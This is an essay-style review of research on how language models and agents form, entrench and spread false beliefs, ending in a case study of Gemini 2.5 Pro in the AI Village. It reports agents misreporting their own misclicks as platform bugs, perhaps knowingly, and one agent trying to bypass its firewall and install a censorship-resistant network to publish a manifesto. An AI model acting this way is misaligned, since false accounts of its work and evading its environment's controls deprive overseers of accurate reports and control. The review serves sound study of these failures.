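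The generator was as unreliable as before, so this result fits the two-factor prediction that better evaluation can prevent false beliefs even when the generator keeps producing false ideas. It is also a clear case of an evaluator failing because of gaps in its training. But these agents don't store claims between sessions, and whether a target is reachable has a definite answer that they can learn by acting. In a language model, the same network proposes and judges claims, so it is harder to tell whether generation or evaluation has failed.

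### Beliefs that harden without evidence

One way to test a model's judgement is to track how its beliefs change as it reasons. After one failed export, the probability that the tool is broken is 21%. The next call has a 67% chance of lowering that to 3% and a 33% chance of raising it to 57%, so the expected probability after the call is still 21%. A Bayesian reasoner's expected future probability always equals its current one, because if it expected to become more confident, it should already be more confident. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

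He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used it to measure what they call belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update in favour of what one already believes. They fitted the regression

$$\Delta b = \beta_1 \, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the belief at the start, from 0 to 1, $\Delta b$ is how much it changes, and $\epsilon$ is the part of the change that the starting belief doesn't predict. The score is $\beta_1$, which should be zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones. Suppose a model has a score of 0.1 and leaves beliefs of 50% unchanged. A belief of 70% would rise to 72% after one step of reasoning and to about 82% after five, without any new evidence.

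Six models reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning and estimated the belief at each step. These are the scores per step when the models had no special instructions:

| Model | Forecasts | Contested opinions | Paper decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
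| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

All but GPT-4o's forecasting score differed significantly from zero. With other instructions included, 51 of 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning were positive. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. But when two copies of a model debated each other about forecasts, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

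Greater entrenchment was associated with less accurate forecasts. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of a probability, which is 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. When models reasoned step by step, a martingale score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a martingale score of 0.04 corresponded to one worse than 0.25. They didn't find this link for decisions about papers.

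Independent random errors in GPT-4o's readings would lower the scores, so they can't explain the positive results. The models' writing style might, because a model that already favours an answer may open cautiously and state its view more firmly as it goes on. In that case, the reasoning reveals the belief rather than strengthening it. The three negative scores are odd, because all three occurred when the models had instructions to stick to their first opinion about a paper.

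The results suggest that an agent could turn a guess into a firm claim just by thinking about it. That would help explain how a false belief starts and perhaps how it grows. But the models received no outside evidence as they reasoned, so the study can't show whether they would have rejected a false belief when a PDF appeared.

### Wrong answers held with confidence

*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a delusion as a wrong answer in which the model has more confidence than it has, on average, in its correct answers. Xu, Yang and colleagues measured confidence in several ways, including the probability the model gives to its words, how often it repeats an answer, and how sure it says it is when asked. Qwen2.5-72B answered 25% of trivia questions incorrectly, and between 23% and 72% of those errors were delusions, depending on the measure.

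These rates are high partly because of how they are defined. If a model's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, roughly half of its errors would have confidence above its average for correct answers. A high rate may therefore mean only that the confidence measure is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues found that models prompted to reconsider were more likely to stand by these errors than by other errors. The models were also less willing to decline the questions, and training them to reject the wrong answers worked less well. Any reasoner should be slower to abandon a confident answer, whether it is true or false, so the resemblance to a delusion does not by itself show that evaluation is impaired. To show that, researchers would have to give a model equally strong evidence against true and false answers it held confidently, and find that it gave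 up the false ones less readily. These errors also come from training, not from a memory file.

### Evidence that agents notice and don't use

A better way to tell whether a model lacks an ability or just isn't using it is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026), agents answered 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. The researchers made altered copies of each data file. Some copies lacked the evidence for the correct answer, and others contained evidence for a different answer.

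In one run, Zhang and Li asked an agent which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels, after deleting the correct answer, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". Agents that used Claude models answered 95% of the original questions correctly, and 83% when they were given no data. The 95% fell to 41% when Zhang and Li gave credit only if the agent also reacted to missing evidence and followed reversed evidence.

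The agents could analyse the data. On ten questions about genes, they followed the reversed evidence in 58% of runs when they could see the genes' names and in 93% when the names were hidden. Their knowledge of biology seems to have made them less likely to follow the data in the file.

This reasoning may be sound. PECAM1 does mark those cells, and a biologist whose data contradicted the textbooks might well suspect the file. On the prediction-error account, the agent assigns more precision to its background knowledge than to the data, and can't use that knowledge once the names are removed. Whether the weighting is wrong depends on how often such files are misleading. But once an agent has noticed that the evidence is gone, it should at least qualify its answer.

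Agents may also be bad at using evidence in general. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 25,000 runs of agents on eight kinds of scientific task, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled steps of the agents' reasoning as, for example, forming a hypothesis, testing it or updating a belief. In 68% of the records, the agents ignored evidence they had gathered, and in 71% they never updated a belief. Only 26% of the records included a belief revised because a result had refuted it.

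Some of these agents may have had no belief to revise. They ignored evidence most often, in 82% of records, on tasks that mainly required them to carry out a known procedure. On tasks where they had to work out something unknown, such as the structure of a molecule, they ignored it in 60% of records. That rate is still high, and it is a stronger sign of a general failure to use evidence than any result about a single question.

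Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the problem to the models rather than the software around them. Differences in reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success that their statistical model explained, and the choice of software accounted for 1.5%. However, they compared only two common software designs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) tested a protocol that makes an agent state its belief and update it after each piece of evidence. An agent that only planned its work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs, whereas an agent using the protocol completed the full cycle from hypothesis to revised belief.

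A protocol that requires written updates will produce them, and the planning agent may have revised its beliefs without recording the change. The result therefore doesn't show that the updates were good. But the checker that Luo and colleagues added to their PoS system improved an agent's results, and it used the same model as the agent. Together, these findings suggest that at least some of the failure comes from models not using an ability they already have.

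### The same mistake from someone else

If a model is lenient with itself, it should correct a mistake more often when the mistake appears to come from another source. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by inserting an error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either into the user's message or into the model's own reply, and letting the model continue. The measure is

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after the error in its own reply}}{\text{accuracy after the same error from the user}}$$

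The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that didn't reason before answering, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models could correct these errors when a user appeared to have made them, so inability doesn't explain the blind spot.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time after an error in its own reply. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and turning thinking on raised it to 89.4%. Thinking models generally had little or no blind spot, just as the Qwen3 thinking models resisted self-conditioning.

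Tsui traces the problem to training data. Words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", are almost absent from the examples typically used to train non-thinking models, but common in examples written by thinking models. Training one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Similarly, Zhao's evaluators judged impossible targets badly because their training included none.

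Leniency seems to explain fewer of the mistakes that models make naturally. When Tsui took errors that models had made and missed, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They had the knowledge to catch at least that many, and may have been able to catch more. The test also changes more than who made the error. A model starts a fresh reply when the error is presented as the user's, instead of continuing its own sentence, and a fresh reply may make correction easier.

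In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a multiple-choice question and one of its answers, placed either in the model's turn or in the user's. In both cases, they then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer was in their own turn, depending on how they expressed their confidence. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B on one measure to 46 points for Qwen3 30B on another.

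The models' confidence was generally closer to their accuracy when the answer came from the user, so most of the error was in how they judged answers in their own turn, not in excessive suspicion of users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how sure the model is.

### Stubborn until someone objects

Models also have an apparently opposite fault, which is that they can give way too easily. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied both faults in one experiment, mostly with Google's Gemma 3 12B:

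1. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two answers.
2. They asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing it with "xx".
3. They also told it that another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, agreed, disagreed or had given an answer that was hidden. The other model didn't exist.
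4. The model gave a final answer, which they compared with that of a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule.

The model changed its mind in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the researchers told it that the first answer came from another model of similar size, it changed its mind about equally often whether the answer was visible or hidden. In an easy test with odd and even numbers, they replaced the model's own answer with a wrong one, and the model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't blindly copying what it saw.

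The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the model's final confidence in its first answer and the confidence Bayes' rule would give.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

The model gave disagreement far too much weight. When its first answer was hidden, it lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have and switched answers 85% of the time. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-answer question provides no information, but the model usually switched to such an adviser's answer unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

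Suppose a model is 75% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 3 by 3/7, which gives 56%, so the model should keep its answer. If it overreacts 2.6-fold, its confidence falls to about 26% and it switches. Kumaran and colleagues found that the model overreacted about twofold when its first answer was visible. That alone would lower its confidence to 37.5%, but seeing its own answer adds about 21 points. This leaves it at about 58%, close to the correct 56%, because the two large errors nearly cancel out.

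Giving way so easily is very unlike a delusion. People with the Capgras delusion ignore their friends' testimony or explain it away, while Gemma could lose confidence because of an adviser that was no more accurate than chance. GPT-4o and o1-preview also showed the stubbornness, but all of these models are old.

Recent models seem to give in to users less often. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested eleven frontier models on questions that came with a wrong suggestion from a user. The suggestions swayed them on 0.6% to 5.9% of trivia questions and 3.1% to 11.8% of questions about common misconceptions, compared with 24% across both sets for the small model Qwen3-8B. The suggestions came before the model answered, so the figures may not apply when a user objects afterwards.

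A belief can also stay entrenched after the agent agrees with a user who disputes it, if the agent never edits its memory file.

### Impaired judgement or misplaced precision?

Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right when its first answer was hidden and it received no advice, and it responded to agreement nearly as Bayes' rule requires. A general impairment in evaluating claims should have made its confidence wrong almost everywhere. The errors appeared when Gemma was shown its own answer, which added no evidence, and when it received advice that disagreed with that answer. Both look like mistakes about how much a source should count, which is what "misplaced precision" means in the prediction-error account.

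Leniency fits this description too, because the models gave the same claim different weights depending on whose turn it appeared in. The description also explains how a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed, whereas a general reluctance to revise beliefs explains only the stubbornness.

However, a single misjudgement of an adviser's reliability can't explain all of Gemma's behaviour. Suppose it treated a 70% accurate adviser as 90% accurate. From a starting confidence of 75%, disagreement would lower its confidence 2.7 times as much as it should, close to what Kumaran and colleagues found. Agreement would raise it 1.7 times as much as it should, but the actual ratio was only 1.1. So the model must have given the same adviser more weight for disagreeing than for agreeing. A prediction-error theorist could reply that disagreement is more surprising than agreement, and that delusions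 begin with overreacting to surprises.

That reply shows how flexible the account is, since weights chosen after the fact can fit almost any pattern. Kumaran and colleagues partly avoided this problem. They used factual questions to estimate the weights for agreement, disagreement and seeing one's own answer, and the same weights closely predicted how Gemma behaved on mathematics problems. So the weights seem to be fairly stable features of the model, at least in brief exchanges about multiple-choice questions.

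The case for a broader impairment is stronger in longer work, where Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents ignored evidence on every kind of task. Misplaced precision could also explain this if the agents consistently gave too little weight to their tools' results, but nobody has measured those weights. An agent that never compares results with its beliefs would leave much the same record.

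It is also unclear how much weight an agent gives its own memory file. The agent reads its old claims as input, so it might judge them as strictly as a user's claims. But how strongly Gemma held to the first answer depended on whether it treated that answer as its own, and an agent treats its memory file as its own. An experimenter could test this by giving two copies of an agent the same false note and the same successful export, and telling only one copy that another agent had written the note.

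## A recorded case: Gemini 2.5 Pro and the hostile computer

Most experiments on how models judge claims last a few minutes, but Gemini 2.5 Pro has worked in the AI Village since April 2025. By November 2026 it had taken more than 358,000 actions on its computer, according to AI Digest's profile of the agent, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. For much of that time it blamed its own mistakes on software bugs, and in 2026 it began blaming them on an enemy inside the computer. Staff or other agents corrected it at least four times, so the records show what happened to the belief after each correction.

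The records should be read with some caution. Claude models wrote many of AI Digest's summaries, which carry a warning about possible inaccuracies. One of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had taken part in the events it summarised.

### A message in a bottle

In June 2025 the Village's staff asked four agents to open online shops and compete to make the most profit. Gemini 2.5 Pro later wrote an account of the contest, published by AI Digest as *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. The agent described a sign-up form that Firefox had blocked, a "Publish" button that didn't respond, and a drawing program that opened whenever it tried to continue. In notes added to the account, the staff explain that most of these "bugs" were the agent's own mistakes. It tended to misclick or fill in fields wrongly and then blame the system. The staff confirm one real fault, in the software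 that connected the agent to its terminal.

On 9 July the agent published a plea for help on a public website. In the text, quoted in Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #5* (2026), it called itself "trapped by a series of catastrophic system failures" and denied that its strategy was to blame. It already had evidence against this account. Its shop had been open for almost a week, and the help desk had replied to its email, though it ignored the reply.

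Two staff members stepped in the next day. One found that the agent was clicking on the wrong things because it was misusing the tool that gives the position of a button on the screen. After a restart and some encouragement, the agent put a T-shirt on sale. It sold four items in all, although it had thought nobody was visiting its shop.

The agent called the experience humbling. But in the account it wrote afterwards, it still described the problems as bugs, and it suggested giving its $22 profit to a project that makes browsers more stable.

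### One correction against 37 errors

In September 2025 the director, Adam, told all the agents that almost every bug they had reported was a misclick or a misunderstanding. He said they should have "a very strong prior on operator error". The same advice would have helped the sales agent after its failed export.

Tekofsky suggests in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* why such advice has little effect. An agent that has recorded 37 interface errors expects its next misclick to be an interface error too, and records it as the 38th. If a human then explains that the interface is fine, the agent's memory contains one correction and 38 reports of errors.

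Suppose that each recorded failure is only 1.2 times as probable with a broken interface as with a working one. An agent that treats 37 failures as independent evidence will multiply the odds of a broken interface by

$$1.2^{37} \approx 850$$

If the director is 100 times as likely to deny a fault when there isn't one as when there is, his correction divides the odds of a fault by 100. They are still 8.5 times as high as at the start.

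An agent that reasons like this has misunderstood the correction. If it has been clicking in the wrong place all along, that one mistake explains the failures, and they are not evidence about the interface. The agent should reinterpret the whole list in light of the correction, but it has only added the correction to the list as another entry.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did once revise its whole list of named failures. After the director repeated his point in December 2025, the agent recorded the event in its memory as "The Great Misinterpretation". Kozobarich and Horwitz report that it described the listed failures as "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". Ten days later, according to *Why AI Systems Can’t Help Developing Personalities* (Pillay, 2026), the agent was taking part in a chess tournament and again attributed its failures to a broken environment. It asked the help desk to deal with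 "game-breaking bugs". When the staff suggested workarounds, it withdrew and appointed itself the tournament's historian.

### The adversary

By June 2026 the agent had gone from thinking its computer was faulty to believing that an enemy was working against it, and it had written a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" about this enemy. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) counts 58 reports of hostile attacks in a week when the agent was supposed to be playing a text adventure. The agent then tried to install Hyphanet, a censorship-resistant network, to publish the manifesto there.

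On 22 June the staff asked all the other agents to help, and told them to stay true to what they thought was "logical and real". Fifteen agents joined the chat. The session went roughly like this:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for help with a "network blockade". It searched the web for a program to control its firewall, and the search worked. It concluded that the enemy was filtering by keyword and that a specific enough query could get through.
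2. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that it might be wrong. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 advised it not to dismantle the firewall, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 told it bluntly that the problem was in its head.
3. It offered to prove its case with Firestarter, an old firewall program. Claude Opus 4.6 pointed out that the blocked connections in Firestarter were what any normal firewall would block.
4. The others proposed two harmless tests. One used a command called curl to fetch something from the network, and the other simulated the installation of a program. Both worked.
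5. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the results disproved the blockade, and that it was "formally retracting" its theory of a hostile adversary.

By the AI Village staff's count, all this took nine minutes. The agent's memory contained the full correction at the end of that day and still did a week later.

### Did the recovery last?

Two days after the session, the agent's computer froze. The agent spent most of the day posting identical SOS messages about a text-encoding error until an administrator came to help, according to AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026). AI Digest also reports that the agent struggled with a dozen errors the following week while trying to build the game NetHack from its source code. Neither summary mentions an adversary, although the agent could have blamed one again for either event.

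Gemini 2.5 Pro went on blaming bugs. In late October, it couldn't find its tool for sending chat messages among the programs on its computer, so it decided the tool had vanished. Claude Fable 5 explained that the tool had never been a program of that kind, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted this at once. In AI Digest's record, it thanked Fable 5 and said it had convinced itself "the tool was a binary".

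According to the profile from November 2026, the retraction of the adversary theory "didn't hold for long". The profile, which was written by a model, gives no date or example, so the agent may have returned to the theory after the first week, or the phrase may refer to the continuing complaints about bugs. The profile's excerpt from the agent's memory doesn't mention an adversary. It gives "initial overconfidence" as the reason for four failed contributions to a shared project, though it also mentions a critical failure of the graphical interface. In November the agent also reported that a website's search function was "completely broken", then conceded that its own testing was flawed.

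The belief in an adversary therefore seems to have weakened a great deal, but the habit that led to it remained. Coltheart and colleagues attribute relapses in Capgras patients to an abnormal signal that continues, and this explanation fits Gemini 2.5 Pro's case quite well. It went on misclicking after every correction, so it kept getting new reasons to suspect its computer.

### Did the tests change its mind?

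The agent stopped believing in the adversary right after the two tests, so testing seems to have corrected the false belief. AI Digest takes this view in its summary, saying that nobody had asked the right question, which was whether curl worked. If so, the case resembles that of Agent 12, which never tested its belief about jumping.

However, Gemini 2.5 Pro's web search had just succeeded, which also showed that the network worked, and the agent took this as a clue to how the enemy filtered traffic. It could likewise have concluded that the enemy had let the curl test through, since a theory about an enemy that blocks some things and allows others can fit almost any result.

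The other agents argued with Gemini after the search and before the tests. They probably changed how it interpreted a successful connection by presenting the tests as a way to settle the question before anyone touched the firewall. If so, the tests worked only because of what the other agents had told Gemini beforehand.

The staff had told the agent several times that it was misclicking, and this alone had little effect. But those corrections came from one or two people, while in June fifteen agents more or less agreed. The staff had also opened the session by telling Gemini 2.5 Pro they had noticed it was struggling. Nobody tried the tests and the arguments separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

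The agent changed its mind before it wrote the correction into its memory, so the edit can't have started the recovery. The correction may have helped the recovery last into later sessions, but it can't have been enough on its own, because the agent had written an even more sweeping one in December and was blaming bugs again ten days later.

### Did other agents make the same mistakes?

The two-factor argument needs a comparison like the one between Capgras patients and Tranel's frontal patients, with another agent that met the same failures but did not form the belief. Tekofsky seems to offer one in Thing of Things' interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, where she describes Gemini 2.5 Pro's plea for help and adds, "The Claudes do not do this, right?"

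The Claudes may not have had the same failures. Two Claude models had their shops running in the contest while Gemini 2.5 Pro was still trying to log in, so they may have misclicked less, though nobody has published a count of misclicks for each agent. Each agent also has its own computer, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro's account of the contest mentions a terminal that really failed. A one-factor theorist could say that Gemini 2.5 Pro had more failures, and more striking ones, than the other agents.

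An anecdote from another week is harder to explain by misclicks. The staff asked the agents to play as many games as they could, and most played between one and five. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried about 20 and declared them all broken. The last was an idle game, which needs almost no input from the player, and the agent was doing very well at it before deciding that it was broken too.

Other agents also blamed bugs for their own mistakes. In June 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 kept missing with its arrows in a text game because it entered the wrong room numbers. It blamed faulty syntax, but as far as the summary shows, it never concluded that an adversary was working against it. This suggests that blaming a bug isn't enough to make an agent believe in one.

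Gemini 3 Pro is probably the closest comparison, because it belonged to the same family of models, compiled its own catalogue of bugs and received the same correction in December. AI Digest's *Gemini 3 Pro* says that the model immediately retracted the catalogue and apologised. It later wrote, "The environment is stable. We are clumsy." Kozobarich and Horwitz, however, report that it accepted the correction only after a human had failed to reproduce the bugs. Either way, it seems to have given up the theory more thoroughly than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

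But Gemini 3 Pro also formed strange beliefs. When its interface was slow to respond during the chess tournament, it concluded that a human was pressing the buttons for it and getting tired. It filed a request for the human to have some coffee, and afterwards thought its computer was faster. As in Vending-Bench, the failures didn't determine what the agent blamed, since Gemini 2.5 Pro also had trouble with its interface but inferred that the system was hostile.

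The agents' histories also complicate the comparison. By June 2026 Gemini 2.5 Pro had been reading its own notes about failures for more than a year, so the belief could come from the notes, the model or both. The staff can start side villages in which agents have blank memories, and they used one to test how models react when they can't open a Twitter account. A similar test, which nobody seems to have tried, could give Gemini 2.5 Pro a blank memory and give its old memory to a Claude model.

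It is also unclear how far Gemini 2.5 Pro believed its own reports. In the version of its thoughts that viewers can read, it often treated problems as misclicks, while its chat messages and memory continued to describe platform failures. A smaller model may be writing those visible thoughts, which would explain the difference. But Kozobarich and Horwitz also consider that the agent may have known about its misclicks and chosen to report bugs anyway. Its actions are better evidence. It abandoned a tournament and spent weeks fighting an enemy, so the belief meets the definition of an entrenched false belief, whatever its hidden reasoning contained.

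This is the most dramatic story from a very large record, told mostly by people who were looking for interesting behaviour. The model dates from 2025, and more recent agents in the same Village often retract their mistakes within minutes. The staff have published data from more than 1,427 hours of Gemini 2.5 Pro's work, which researchers could use to count how often it blamed a bug and how often it was right.

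### How the bug stories spread

Two days after the director's warning in September 2025, the other agents were behaving much like Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were meant to be holding debates, but they spent the end of the week testing and cataloguing supposed platform failures. According to AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges*, they couldn't reproduce 48% of the bugs they tested. Claude Opus 4.1 observed that this strongly supported the director's view, but the agents carried on with the catalogue. The other 52% may not have been real bugs either, because two agents can make the same mistake.

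Tekofsky writes that Gemini 2.5 Pro "recruited the entire Village" into believing that its computer was malfunctioning. Kozobarich and Horwitz write that the Claudes gave up on tasks because their peers had convinced them that the environment was broken. The agents also once agreed, falsely, that the staff hadn't spoken to them for two months. These observers may exaggerate the role of persuasion, since every agent had failures of its own and could have concluded independently that the computers were malfunctioning.

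In one dispute with the staff, the agents were right. They couldn't find a spreadsheet for one of their projects and asked the staff for help. The staff couldn't find it either and assumed the agents had imagined it, while the agents thought the staff were gaslighting them. The spreadsheet did exist, but o3 had forgotten to name it. This may be the missing document that Kozobarich describes as a hallucination. If so, the agents correctly believed that it existed, and they had some reason to doubt what the staff told them.

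### Two experiments on shared false memories

Many people wrongly remember that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s, although he died in 2013. Psychologists call such a shared false memory the Mandela effect. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether groups of agents develop similar false memories.

*When Agents “Misremember” Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 13 models on a benchmark of 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone. Other agents then argued for a wrong answer, and the model answered again, either straight away or in a new conversation where it had only a summary of the discussion. The table gives results for four of the models when the other agents had no special roles.

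| Model | Wrong when alone | Correct answers lost straight after the discussion | Correct answers lost with only a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 40.3% | 34.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |

GPT-5 recovered almost completely once it could no longer see the discussion, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku kept most of their new mistakes.

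In other groups, the agents played coordinated roles, such as an expert and a doubter who is eventually persuaded. Most models lost even more correct answers straight after these discussions. The summary-only results for these groups seem unreliable. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Xu and colleagues report that 29.6% of its correct answers changed and that 51.3% of all answers were wrong. These figures can't both be true, because the first implies that at most 44.2% were wrong.

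Gemini 2.5 Pro's recovery in June shows that it could change its mind, but its results also cast doubt on how well it weighed the evidence. If other agents can talk it out of two in five correct answers, it might have given in to fifteen agents even if they had been wrong.

Claude 4 Sonnet was much harder to sway than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so unusual gullibility probably doesn't explain why the Claudes adopted the bug stories. The subject may have made the stories easier to believe. The test questions were about facts that models learn in training, but an agent can't know from its training whether a button in the Village works, and its own failed clicks would seem to confirm what Gemini 2.5 Pro said.

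The second experiment is closer to the Village because its agents keep memories and publish what they believe. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put six agents in a network and told one to promote an invented claim. In each of ten rounds, the agents searched a simulated web, exchanged messages and rewrote their private memories. Any agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could find later.

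Yu and colleagues tested 540 claims. When they asked each of ten models directly, none accepted more than 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds in the network, average acceptance among the five agents who had not been told to promote the claim ranged from 35% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for Qwen3-32B, with Claude Opus 5 at 40% and GPT-5.5 at 50%.

Some of this was reasonable, because the claims concerned invented things that the other web pages never mentioned. The agents saw no evidence against them, and an agent that reads about a new product has little reason to doubt that it exists. But the Qwen models also accepted 82% of the claims that the researchers had classed as impossible.

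### Many voices, one source

In Yu and colleagues' network, an agent could eventually find articles by several authors that all seemed to confirm the claim, though every article traced back to the same fabricator. Suppose an agent in the Village says the chat window is broken, and three others repeat this without checking. If one report multiplies the odds by 5, a listener who counts all four as independent will multiply them by 625. The sales agent made the same error when it counted one failed export four times, but its copies were in its own notes rather than in other agents' messages.

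Agents seem to be influenced by how many others hold a view. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku lost about 37% of their correct answers with one other agent present and about 56% with seven. When the Village's agents had to elect a leader, some voted for DeepSeek because it already had the most votes, so their votes weren't evidence that it was a good candidate.

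Neither experiment measured double counting directly, because the researchers didn't vary whether the peers' claims had a common source. In Yu and colleagues' network, increasing the number of fabricators from one to five raised acceptance only from 84% to 88%. A single fabricator convinced most of the agents, so repetition may matter less than how readily they accept the first report.

Newer agents in the Village sometimes take this problem into account. Claude Opus 5, which spent months disproving mathematical conjectures, often had other agents rerun its programs. It came to label these reruns "determinism checks, not independent verification", because a faulty program gives everyone the same wrong answer. Once, four agents ran its code and found no problem, but two agents who read the code found two defects.

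### Removing the source

A person with a delusion can also pass it on to someone close to them, often a relative who has little contact with anyone else. Psychiatrists call this folie à deux. Doctors have traditionally separated the two people, and the second often improves.

Yu and colleagues removed the fabricator after five rounds and let the other agents continue for five more. Their acceptance of its claims changed by less than one percentage point for both models tested, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, whether the claims were plausible or impossible. The fabricator's articles were still on the web, and the agents still had their memories and one another's messages. Similarly, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from the Village wouldn't remove the bug reports that other agents had already saved.

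Correcting the claim worked better than telling the agents to think independently. In the network of Qwen3-8B agents, acceptance of the claim was 84% after the fabricator left. It fell to 57% when the researchers added articles that refuted the claim, and to 28% when they sent a correction to every agent. A general instruction to think independently, which the agents had from the start, lowered it only to 80%.

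Training agents to resist their peers can make them less reliable when those peers are right. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B only on examples of resisting false stories, and it then abandoned 38.5% of its correct answers even when the other agents were right. When they added examples of accepting good advice, this fell to 1.1%, and the model still resisted most of the false stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have needed to accept good advice as well as resist false stories, since the agents who talked it out of believing in its adversary in June were right.
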